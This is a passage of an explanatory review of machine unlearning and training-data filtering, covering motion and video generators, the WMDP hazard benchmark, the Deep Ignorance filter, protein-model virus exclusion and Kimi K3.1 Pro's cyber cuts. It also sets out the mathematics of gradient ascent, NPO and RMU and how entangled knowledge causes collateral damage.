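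Some of the missing figures would not have been hard to produce. De Matteis and colleagues had already counted taekwondo and kung fu clips separately when they described the violent content of Motion-X, so they could have scored them separately too. Finding dance clips would take another keyword search, with the usual errors. Stage combat would be harder to find from captions alone.

### Subtracting a harmful skill

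Wang and colleagues object that harmless prompts also use the codes LCR replaces, so overwriting a code to stop a punch would disturb everyday movements that contain it. They add that a fixed stock of codes makes movement jerkier in any case. The first objection follows from how LCR works, and the invented throwing code shows how such a disturbance could happen. But they could not test it directly because they did not have LCR's source code. The small average loss on HumanML3D suggests that the problem is limited there, at least for common movements.

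Their alternative, *SafeMo*, uses DiP, a model that generates continuous movement without a codebook. It first makes a copy of the model worse on purpose. Wang and colleagues attach a small set of extra parameters to DiP and train only these. On unsafe clips, the training rewards accurate violent movement. It also uses versions of the clips with their segments shuffled or played backwards, to broaden what the extra parameters learn. On safe clips, it pushes the copy away from the original model's behaviour. The difference between the bad model and the original, Δθ, is supposed to capture the harmful skill. The second stage subtracts it:

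θ_safe = θ_0 − αΔθ,

where θ_0 stands for the original parameters and α controls how much to subtract. Training the copy to be bad at safe movement seems odd, but the subtraction reverses the sign. If the copy learned to walk badly, subtracting that change should help to preserve walking.

The static version uses α = 1 for every prompt. The gated version first uses a language model to classify the prompt, then sets α to 2 if the prompt is labelled unsafe and 0.05 if it is labelled safe, so it works partly as a filter at the point of use. A dancer gets almost the original model if the prompt passes the classifier, but gets the full subtraction if the oversensitive classifier flags it.

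Removal was strong on HumanML3D, where R@1 on violent prompts fell from 0.308 to 0.168 for the static version and 0.086 for the gated one. On safe prompts it fell from 0.482 to 0.335 and 0.386, a relative loss of about 30% and 20%. LCR lost about 2% from its own starting point. The subtraction may not explain all of DiP's loss. In a separate test on safe prompts, DiP scored only 0.376 with the subtraction switched off, compared with 0.378 for the gated version and 0.317 for the static one. On this evidence, the gated version did not reduce performance on safe prompts, while the static version clearly did, but the paper doesn't explain why the starting point was so much lower than 0.482. For Motion-X it gives no score for the original DiP, so the loss there is unknown.

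Wang and colleagues present both versions as better than LCR at preserving safe movement. Their static version scored 0.335, which was 16.7% above the 0.287 they list for LCR with MoMask. The 0.287 comes from the preprint by De Matteis and colleagues, who revised it to 0.508 in the AAAI version. They also revised the original MoMask's score from 0.290 to 0.520. RECE's score rose even more, from 0.121 to 0.493, which changed its measured effect on the model from ruinous to modest. With the revised figures, LCR scores higher on safe prompts, though the comparison is rough because the two papers used different base models and word lists.

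The two papers also define good forgetting differently. De Matteis and colleagues want FID on violent prompts to be close to that of the retain-only model. LCR reached 15.659 on HumanML3D, against a target of 16.358. Wang and colleagues treat higher FID on violent prompts as better, provided that the scores on safe prompts hold up. Their gated version reached 31.147, which they report as two and a half times stronger forgetting than LCR. Their own retain-only model scored 3.002, so by the first standard the gated version's FID is about ten times too high. On their code page, De Matteis and colleagues present their paper's results with a note that lower FID indicates successful suppression, which contradicts the paper.

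The disagreement matters to anyone whose legitimate prompt is treated as unsafe. Given a prompt for karate practice, a retain-only model would tend to produce something plausible from the safe movements it was trained on. Wang and colleagues report that their gated version tends to respond to unsafe prompts by standing nearly still or repeating a simple pattern, and that stronger subtraction makes the feet slide across the floor. They acknowledge this as over-suppression, but it improves the score if higher FID is always counted as better.

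In Wang and colleagues' user survey, participants rated how well movements matched safe prompts at 4.64 out of 5. The safe prompts illustrated in the paper include climbing stairs, jumping, taking a big step to the left and jogging on the spot, but none involves dance or martial arts. These movements have little in common with a punch or a kick, so a high rating for them is weak evidence that the model can still generate a waltz or a judo throw.

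### Removing dancing and fighting from video

*FOMO*, published in September 2026, removes movements from the video generator HunyuanVideo and measures what else changes in the video. It uses pairs of prompts, such as a person running and a person walking. An unchanged copy of the generator processes both prompts, and a small set of extra parameters is then trained to make the internal response to the first prompt resemble the response to the second. To target movement rather than appearance, the method acts only on the parts of the network whose output varies most from frame to frame. A second training term keeps the rest of the scene close to the original generator's output, without a retain set.

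An AI model then checked new videos for the target movement. On average, the share of videos that contained it fell from 96.67% to 12.50%. The main text lists walking among the six movements, but the detailed results cover brandishing a knife instead. In the table, scene similarity compares matching frames before and after unlearning, and a score of 1 would mean no measurable change.

| Movement removed | Replacement | Videos with the movement, before | After | Scene similarity |
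|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Walking | 100% | 20% | 0.74 |
| Jumping | Standing still | 85% | 0% | 0.66 |
| Dancing | Standing still | 100% | 10% | 0.67 |
| Fighting | Talking calmly | 95% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Brandishing a knife | Holding a knife down | 100% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Sticking out the tongue | Looking forward, mouth closed | 100% | 0% | 0.78 |

Every percentage is a multiple of five, which suggests about twenty videos for each movement, so small differences mean little. But the two movements that still appeared most often after removal had the replacements most similar to them. Running differs from walking mainly in speed and gait, and brandishing a knife differs from holding it down mainly in what the arm does. Fighting and talking calmly have much less in common, and fighting disappeared completely. If this pattern holds more widely, it would be hard to remove assault while keeping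 sparring, because those two look more alike than any pair in the table.

Fighting also had the lowest scene similarity. Some change is unavoidable when two people stop fighting and start to talk, and the paper acknowledges that scenes sometimes have to change to make sense. But the judge received only the name of each action, without a definition, so "fighting" could include a boxing match or a rehearsed film scene. A score of 0% then means that the model lost those too.

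The scene measure compares a video of someone fighting with its altered version, and checks whether the street, the clothes and the people are still similar. It doesn't test whether a model can still show judo or a tango after fighting has been removed. The researchers did test the generator's other abilities broadly, but only on the version with nudity removed. In that test, its score for human actions fell from 90 to 85.

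Their experiments with objects are closer to the kind of test that is missing for movement. They removed ten objects one at a time, including a golf ball, a parachute and a French horn, and each time checked whether the generator could still produce the other nine. An image classifier recognised those nine in 66.62% of frames on average, compared with 71.12% for the original generator. The same design would work for movement, with fighting removed and boxing, judo, ballet and stage combat scored separately.

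## How is hazardous knowledge separated from ordinary science?

Specialists have helped more with removing hazardous science than with the movement experiments, where the words in a caption mostly decided whether a clip was harmful. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had experts in biology, chemistry and computer security write questions that mark out dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, then used the papers behind the biology questions to build a filter for training data. The question writers' decision about one topic can therefore affect whether a model is trained on a web page about another.

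### A test that stands in for dangerous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The models that Li and colleagues tested are long out of date, but researchers still widely use the questions.

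Li and colleagues wrote a test made of safer proxy questions, because publishing questions about the dangerous knowledge itself would spread it. They sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general science, such as basic cell biology, which a model should keep. The highest is the hazard itself, such as instructions for a weapon. The questions come from the middle level, which includes expert virology. Li and colleagues expect a model that loses this level to lose most of the highest level too.

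The questions were chosen by their relation to a hazard. Some cover precursors, meaning work that comes earlier on the same path. For example, research that makes existing pathogens more dangerous comes before the design of new ones. Others cover neighbouring topics. Chemistry ranges from harmless to very sensitive topics, so these questions stay close to the boundary without crossing it. A third group covers components, such as the parts of a cyberweapon that have mainly offensive uses.

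To decide which topics to include, they first worked out the stages an attacker would go through and then wrote questions for each stage.

| Field | Questions | Topic categories |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Dual-use virology; bioweapons and bioterrorism; reverse genetics; enhanced potential pandemic pathogens; viral vector research; expanding access |
| Chemistry | 408 | General knowledge; synthesis; sourcing; purification; analysis; deployment; bypassing detection; miscellaneous |
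| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | Background knowledge; reconnaissance; weaponisation and vulnerability discovery; exploitation; post-exploitation |

Several of the biology categories are also active areas of medicine. Gene therapy, for example, depends on viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits but include the topic because they believe that wide public access to it has little value and could do harm. This is a judgement about who needs the knowledge, similar to De Matteis and colleagues' suggestion that professional animators could keep the full motion model. A patient reading about a gene therapy trial might judge the value of public access differently. Li and colleagues mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, because losing it would hurt legitimate users.

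Experts also flagged questions that were too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues kept the 122 in biology as a private test of whether the proxy works. Zephyr-7B, a small language model, was about as accurate on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that removing the middle level also removes some of the knowledge just above it. But the private questions came from the same writers and the same process, so they are probably closer to the public questions than to the knowledge that would matter most to an attacker. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together.

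A model without any knowledge of these subjects could also score well above chance by guessing from the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Given only the options, three language models all picked the correct answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions from their main multiple-choice test, leaving 868.

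### Texts to forget and texts to keep

An unlearning method needs text to work on. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the research papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, that the question writers had used as sources. Li and colleagues did not use the questions themselves because they wanted methods that could remove a whole area of knowledge from a limited sample. The retain set is a sample of papers from across general biology, excluding the forget papers and any paper that matches keywords for the question topics.

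The keyword exclusion keeps the two sets well apart, but it also leaves some papers out of both. For example, a paper on a vaccine against one of the viruses in the questions is missing from the forget set if no question writer used it, and its keywords keep it out of the retain set. The retain set therefore protects botany and cell biology, which were in little danger, but doesn't directly protect the legitimate research closest to the hazard.

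For cybersecurity, the candidate passages came from a search for attack-related terms on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A language model, Mixtral, rated each passage from 0 to 10, and only passages that scored at least 9 entered the forget set. The rating instructions separate text that discusses hacking from text with enough detail for someone to carry it out, so a general textbook passage should get a low score. This is a much finer distinction than a word list can make, but it still doesn't separate attack from defence, since some of the search terms name routine defensive work. "Fuzzing" means feeding a program unexpected inputs to find its bugs, and a "red team" attacks an organisation's systems with its permission. Attackers use the same techniques without permission, and the data usually doesn't show whether permission was given.

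Li and colleagues built the cybersecurity retain set from searches for ordinary computing topics, such as databases and operating systems, but they used neither of their retain sets in their main experiments. Their unlearning method, RMU, disrupts a model's internal activity on the forget texts and is meant to preserve it on the retain texts. It worked better when the two sets had little in common, so they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set for both subjects. They acknowledge that the method then cannot determine exactly which knowledge to keep, and the models' scores in introductory virology and computer security fell sharply.

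### Why chemistry stayed in the models

Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions only to measure hazardous knowledge. They said they did not unlearn chemistry because they were less certain that the benefit would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities.

Unlearning might greatly reduce a model's usefulness for ordinary chemistry, seemingly because the hazardous material overlaps with basic science. Of the 408 chemistry questions, 127 are in the general knowledge category, which covers the basic science of the materials and their properties. Li and colleagues also explain that deploying a chemical weapon requires an understanding of properties such as solubility and density, which students learn in any chemistry course. It would be hard to remove that understanding from a model and keep the model useful to a student.

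They consider biology the best candidate for unlearning because some of its categories are mainly offensive. Their example is the history of bioweapons programmes, which they think a model could lose without becoming much worse at general biology or at helping to develop countermeasures. That seems right for a vaccine researcher, although a historian or an arms inspector would notice the loss. They say most cybersecurity knowledge serves both attackers and defenders. Understanding how to detect unusual network activity could help an intruder blend in, but could also help a power company notice the intruder. They still unlearned cybersecurity knowledge, and recommended combining unlearning with other measures to avoid putting defenders at a disadvantage.

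### A filter for training data

O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of the data before training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and some only on what remained after filtering, so they could compare the original with true retain-only models. The first training phase used 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages, and the second used 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture with many scientific papers and practice tasks.

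The filter began with a word list, which O'Brien and colleagues made from 15,231 of the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, keeping others for testing. They used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in everyday text, then to check whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. Next, they compared how often each term appeared in the hazardous papers and in general biology papers. They kept a term if the hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its use, so a term could stay on the list even if it was somewhat more common in ordinary biology.

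The final list has 6,178 terms. A published random sample of 100 includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "bioinformatics" (the use of computing to study biological data). Documents with fewer than two listed terms went straight into the training data, and more than 91% of documents in the first phase passed this way. The rest could go on to the next step.

That step was a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT that O'Brien and colleagues trained to recognise hazardous text. Its training data included the WMDP papers, with the forget papers as hazardous examples and the general biology papers as harmless ones. Most web pages are not scientific papers, so Llama models rewrote some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles. Llama also labelled about 75,000 web documents that the word list had flagged. The original expert-selected papers made up less than a quarter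 of the hazardous examples.

The classifier scores each part of a document from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues removed the whole document if any part scored above 0.0105. They chose such a low threshold to miss as little hazardous text as possible, and accepted that they would also remove some harmless text.

The filter had two main versions. The strong version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first phase, or about 35 million, and 9.36% in the second. The weak version did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. Both versions greatly reduced the models' scores on the WMDP biology questions with little effect on general knowledge.

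### What the filter removed by mistake

On a test collection of papers and web pages, the word list caught 98% of the documents labelled hazardous, but only 44% of the documents it caught had that label. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure the error rate on the training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. It can be roughly gauged from another model they trained, for which they used the classifier in both phases and raised the threshold to 0.5. They then removed a document only if the classifier rated some part of it more likely hazardous than harmless, and the share removed fell to 0.94% in the first phase and 2.02% in the second.

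If the classifier's predictions are about right, roughly eight out of nine documents that the word list removed from the first phase were harmless. In the second phase, more than half of the documents that the weak version removed were also harmless. These are only estimates, because the classifier also makes mistakes, but they fit with what O'Brien and colleagues found when they read a random sample of the documents removed by the weak version.

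General discussion of COVID-19 often caused errors. The sample includes a news report about oil prices, which mentions a new variant of the virus, and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Another text contains sentences to translate into French, one of which is about drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that translation exercises confused the classifier because its training data was only in English. Most removals from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, also appeared to be mistakes, including the removal of a programmer's question about how to protect code from copying.

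Losing one basketball article hardly matters, but the errors follow a pattern. The filtered data contains less text about the social and economic effects of the pandemic, and a test of general knowledge may have too few questions on the subject to reveal the resulting gap in a model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

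Other removals are harder to classify. The sample includes a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, and an answer about how to make the antibiotic amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria. A doctor would call all three ordinary medicine, but they are close in subject to the papers that the classifier learned to treat as hazardous, so removing them may not be an error by the filter's own standard.

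This limits what a better classifier could achieve. O'Brien and colleagues expect improvements to be a manageable engineering problem, which is plausible for oil prices and basketball. For the hepatitis study, the labels are the harder problem. A paper counted as hazardous if WMDP's writers had used it for a question, even if they needed only one paragraph, just as a single kick put a whole clip in the forget set for movement. O'Brien and colleagues, who used WMDP's boundary, acknowledge that a real system needs a careful one between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and that they didn't try to draw it.

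### Leaving viruses out of protein models

Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as other language models learn from words. Biologists use them to predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation. Developers can filter the training data by organism, because sequence databases record which species each protein comes from. For example, ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins, and Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

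In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, compared filters of different widths. They defined six sets of proteins, each contained in the one before:

- all viral proteins and their close relatives, including some from non-viral organisms
- all viral proteins
- proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes
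- proteins from viruses that infect humans
- proteins from viral pathogens of concern
- proteins from influenza A

They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without one of the first four sets and compared them with models trained on everything.

In the largest model, leaving all viral proteins out of training barely changed predictions of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. Predictions of which parts of a non-viral protein touch each other improved by 0.6 percentage points, while the same predictions for viral proteins became 2.8 points worse. For mutations in viral proteins, the average correlation between predicted and measured effects, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell by 0.124. Losses on viral proteins were generally greater in larger models. Further training on the excluded proteins can restore the lost performance at modest cost.

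This separation is much cleaner than the one the motion models achieved on Motion-X, but it divides viral from non-viral proteins, and legitimate research uses both. Maiwald and colleagues treat every viral protein as something to forget, so the predictions vaccine researchers need get worse as the filter improves. The two widest filters also remove viruses that infect only bacteria, even though researchers study these viruses as possible alternatives to antibiotics. Evo 2's narrower exclusion leaves them in.

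The damage within the viral group also didn't follow the level of concern. Most of the loss in predicting hidden parts of sequences came from viruses that infect humans but are not on the list of pathogens of concern. When all viral proteins were missing from the largest model's training data, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the measured loss. Performance on mutations showed almost no change for the family that includes influenza, although that result rests on only nine sets of measurements. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their performance there could fall the most. An HIV researcher might therefore lose more from this filter than someone working on influenza, even though the scheme places influenza A in its own set at the centre.

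### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, used data filtering on a far larger model in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training before releasing the model for anyone to download. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the removal also covered the reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks that reward a model for success), and Moonshot aimed to keep general coding skills.

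The company measured the effect with its own test of whether a model can find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled setting. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled. But the earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the released version kept about five sixths of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

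At least two things could explain why so much survived. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so removing material from the later training would not undo what K3 had already learned. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming ability, so a model that becomes much better at understanding and fixing large programs will probably become better at finding their weaknesses, even if it never trains on an example of an attack.

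Moonshot's stated goal was also narrower than removing hacking ability. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing a model "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts took K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it. Moonshot therefore seems to have aimed for an acceptable level of ability relative to other models, whereas WMDP tried to identify knowledge that is dangerous in itself. The acceptable level will rise whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

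Moonshot argued that open models can improve security because they help more organisations inspect and protect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is a good argument, but it is in some tension with the cuts. Organisations inspecting their own software look for the same flaws as attackers do, and test scores depend on finding those flaws as well as exploiting them. A drop from 90.5% to 81% could mean that the model became worse at finding flaws, exploiting them, or both. Unless it became worse only at exploiting them, most defenders would be affected, and even in that case they sometimes need a working attack to show that a flaw is serious.

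The two news reports also describe the removed data differently. Constantin calls it cyberattack-related material, and AsiaOne calls it "cyber-related data", which could include advice on securing a network. If AsiaOne's broader description is accurate, defenders would lose much more useful information.

### Topics, documents, questions, organisms and uses

These projects aimed at different kinds of target, and each kind goes wrong in its own way.

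| Target | Example | What puts something on the harmful side | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | WMDP's categories | Experts judge a whole area | Viral vectors count as hazardous although gene therapy needs them |
| Question set | WMDP scores | The model picks the right option | A model guesses well and appears to have the knowledge |
| Document | The *Deep Ignorance* filter | Listed terms and a classifier score | A report on oil prices disappears because it mentions a virus |
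| Organism | Filtered protein models | A species label in a database | HIV research suffers more than work on influenza |
| Use | Attack or defence in cybersecurity | What someone does with the knowledge | The same search for flaws serves both sides |

Developers worry about how knowledge will be used, but training data seldom show this. They therefore translate use into something they can find in the data, and each translation adds errors. O'Brien and colleagues relied on several translations. WMDP's experts chose topics based on a feared use, then wrote questions on those topics. The papers behind the questions were then used to build a word list and a classifier for filtering web pages. The basketball article was wrongly removed near the end of this process, while gene therapy was misclassified near the start. Checking the final filter more carefully would help only with late errors, such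 as the removal of the basketball article.

Species labels avoid most of these steps, which is probably why the protein filters separated their two groups so well. But a label that very reliably identifies a protein's origin is still a poor guide to how someone will use the protein. A narrower set, such as pathogens of concern, is more closely tied to the feared use, but vaccine research also concentrates on those pathogens.

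Regulators can target use more directly. AsiaOne reports that draft Chinese export controls would ban exporting AI technology for generating malware but only restrict tools that find vulnerabilities. The draft treats an activity with few legitimate uses more severely than one that defenders need every day. A data filter can't easily make the same distinction if much of the ability to find and exploit flaws comes from learning to program, as the Kimi result suggests.

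O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering hazardous biology worked well, whereas filtering toxic text has sometimes left models easier to misuse. They tentatively suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Hacking seems to combine specialised facts with a general skill. Filtering may remove some of the facts, but a model learns the skill from the same code it uses to learn programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

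## Why does removing harmful knowledge damage legitimate knowledge?

To remove knowledge from a finished model, a developer has to change its parameters, and the same parameters usually serve many subjects. This can damage legitimate knowledge in two ways. The method may be imprecise and disturb knowledge it could have left alone, or a legitimate ability may consist partly of the removed knowledge. Better methods can prevent only the first kind of damage.

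### Raising the error on the forget set

Write p_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the text y after the prompt x. The model's error on that text is −log p_θ(y|x), which is zero when the model is certain of the text and grows as the text becomes less likely. Training repeatedly calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set:

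θ ← θ + η∇[−log p_θ(y|x)],

where ∇ stands for the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is the size of the step.

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reported that gradient ascent made language models forget chosen passages, with little or no general damage to the larger models. But *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, and found that the model's general ability soon fell to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. Gradient ascent increases the model's error on the text it is meant to forget, and because that error has no upper limit, the method has no natural stopping point. The paper also shows, for a simple classifier, that an example the model has already forgotten still changes the parameters about as much as before.

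Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse ones, which here are the texts to forget. If p_0 is the original model's probability for a text, NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) log[1 + (p_θ/p_0)^β],

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Each step is then a gradient-ascent step multiplied by the weight

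W = 2p_θ^β / (p_θ^β + p_0^β).

At the start, p_θ equals p_0, so W is 1 and the two methods make the same update. With β = 1, W falls to about 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters' distance from their original values grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

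Developers usually add a second term that keeps the error low on the retain set. With it, NPO passed TOFU's statistical test on a 7-billion-parameter language model when used to forget 10% of the authors, and with some tuning, 50% and even 90%. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the retain term also improved forgetting, up to a point. They suggest that it preserves ordinary sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent but wrong answers, as a model trained only on the retain set would.

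Both methods can still target too much text. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, give the example of a model that names *Carrie* as Stephen King's first published novel. Only the novel's title carries the fact, but a method that lowers the probability of the whole sentence also makes the ordinary words around it less likely. They direct the training at the words that carry the knowledge, and report better forgetting than earlier methods with about the same retention. Their experiments concern facts about named people and things, where such words are easy to find, but an explanation of a laboratory technique has no single word to target.

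### Disturbing the model's internal activity

Li and colleagues' method for hazardous knowledge, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works inside the model instead of on its answers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. RMU makes the activations on forget texts unusable and holds them steady on retain texts. Its loss, the quantity that training minimises, has two parts:

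L_forget = average over x_f in D_f of (1/n_f) Σ_t ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over x_r in D_r of (1/n_r) Σ_t ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

Here x_f is a forget text with n_f tokens, and x_r is a retain text with n_r tokens. The sum runs over the tokens t of each text. M_new(t) is the activations of the model being changed at one chosen layer, and M_old(t) is those of an untouched copy at the same layer. The squared double bars give the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The vector u is a fixed vector of length 1 in a random direction. The number c sets how far to push the activations along that direction, and α sets the weight of the retain part.

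In RMU, Li and colleagues change only the chosen layer and the two before it. On hazardous text, the unchanged later layers then receive activations they can't use. This suggests how RMU can damage neighbouring subjects. If a harmless virology text produces nearly the same activations as a hazardous one, disrupting the activations for the hazardous text will tend to disrupt them for the harmless one too, unless the retain set contains similar text to preserve them. Li and colleagues avoided similar texts because including them risked teaching the model the hazardous knowledge again.

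Testers may miss the damage if they ask only ordinary questions. *RA²* (2026) describes unlearned models that answer harmless questions well in isolation but become unreliable when a harmless prompt mentions something close to the removed subject. For example, such a model might answer a question about the history of vaccination poorly because the question mentions smallpox.

### Two answers that share a weight

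Researchers use the term "entanglement" when what a model should forget and what it should keep share internal structure. The motion codes used for both kicks and dance are a simple example. For a numerical example, suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b. The strength of its harmful answer is a, the strength of a legitimate answer is a + b, and the strength of a third answer, on another subject, is b.

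| | a | b | Harmful answer | Legitimate answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After removing the harmful answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After repairing the legitimate answer | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. A harmful answer depends only on a, a legitimate answer depends equally on a and b, and a third answer depends on b. An unlearning method that targets only the harmful answer lowers a, which halves the strength of the legitimate answer. Including the legitimate answer in a retain set can repair it by raising b, but this changes the third answer. A larger model has many more parameters and so more ways to repair such damage, but a developer still has to know which answers need repair.

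The damage depends on how heavily the legitimate answer uses the shared weight. If the legitimate answer's strength is s·a + b, where a is the shared weight, removing the harmful answer changes that strength by s, which gives a squared error of s². The error at s = 0.1 is therefore a hundredth of the error at s = 1. If the legitimate answer's strength were just a, no choice of parameters could remove the harmful answer and keep the legitimate one.

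### Changing the entanglement and nothing else

Until recently, the evidence that entanglement causes damage was mostly indirect, because researchers had compared different forget sets or different methods on the same model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt changed the model while keeping the data and methods fixed.

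Wybitul and colleagues trained six language models on the same English Wikipedia articles, with biology as the subject to forget. To vary how entangled biology was with other subjects, they used a training technique from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) that reserves a small part of the network for biology. Training on biology articles changes only that part. The model trains on a random tenth of the other articles with the reserved part switched off, and on the rest with the whole network as usual. Shilov and colleagues delete the reserved part at the end, but Wybitul and colleagues kept it. They used the technique for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps, expecting biology to become more separate from other subjects as the share increased.

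To check this, they took the final-layer activations for 1,024 test passages from each subject area and measured how far apart the areas were. One of their three measures compares the spread within each area with the distance between areas. All three showed biology moving away from the other areas, with the largest jump between the 40% and 60% models.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model: RMU, a version of gradient ascent with a retain term, and a method that trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters away from their original values. They compared the damage at the same amount of forgetting, when error on biology had risen by 0.4. Under RMU and gradient ascent, the rise in error on other subjects was about four times smaller in the most disentangled models than in the most entangled one. Under the third method it was about 1.3 times smaller, and the margins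 of error overlapped.

The fourfold difference for RMU is small in absolute terms, because RMU did very little damage to the retain set in any of the models. The result for gradient ascent is more impressive. It also held for medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which are close to biology, even though the unlearning methods had no examples from those subjects to help preserve them. RMU showed no clear pattern on those subjects.

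Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement. The technique also concentrates biology in a small part of the network, which could make biology easier to remove regardless of entanglement. The models are also tiny by current standards, at 254 million parameters, and the target was ordinary biology rather than anything hazardous. Still, all six models trained on the same articles, so the differences between them can't come from the subject matter. At least part of the overlap between biology and other subjects depends on how a developer trains the model.

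*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) offers some support for the idea that the damage comes from overlap between a model's internal representations of harmful and legitimate knowledge. It first separated the model's activations on texts to be forgotten from those on texts to be retained, without trying to make the model forget anything. An existing unlearning method, applied unmodified, then worked better.

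### Damage close to the forget set

If shared structure causes the damage, the damage should be worst for the examples most similar to the forgotten ones. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, May 2026) tested this in image classifiers by comparing each unlearned model's predictions with those of a retain-only model, example by example. In the main experiment, a classifier had to forget half the training pictures of couches in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The table gives the percentage of pictures each model classified correctly. Local Teacher Distillation is the paper's own method.

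| Model | All retained pictures | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

After gradient ascent, the model recognised slightly fewer of the couches it was supposed to keep than of the couches it was supposed to forget. Gradient ascent had weakened the whole category instead of removing the influence of particular pictures. The average over all retained pictures hides this damage, just as the motion averages could have hidden a loss to dance.

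The retain-only model recognised fewer than half of the new couches, although nobody had applied an unlearning method to it. Dolgova and Stich count as collateral damage only what an unlearned model loses beyond this, and they find that this damage grows with similarity to the forget set. For gradient ascent in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, they prove that the extra squared error on a retained example is proportional to the square of its overlap with the forgotten one, apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. The squared overlap is the s² in the two-parameter example.

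Training on a retain set may not be enough to repair the damage. Some methods give forgotten examples random labels, then train further on the retain set. Dolgova and Stich prove, again for a simplified classifier, that this can restore performance on the retained examples without restoring it on new examples that resemble the forgotten ones. They attribute the problem to the random labels, which conflict with what a retain-only model would have predicted. Local Teacher Distillation replaces those labels with the predictions of a small model trained only on the retained pictures most similar to the forget set. This brought accuracy on retained couches back to 97.4%.

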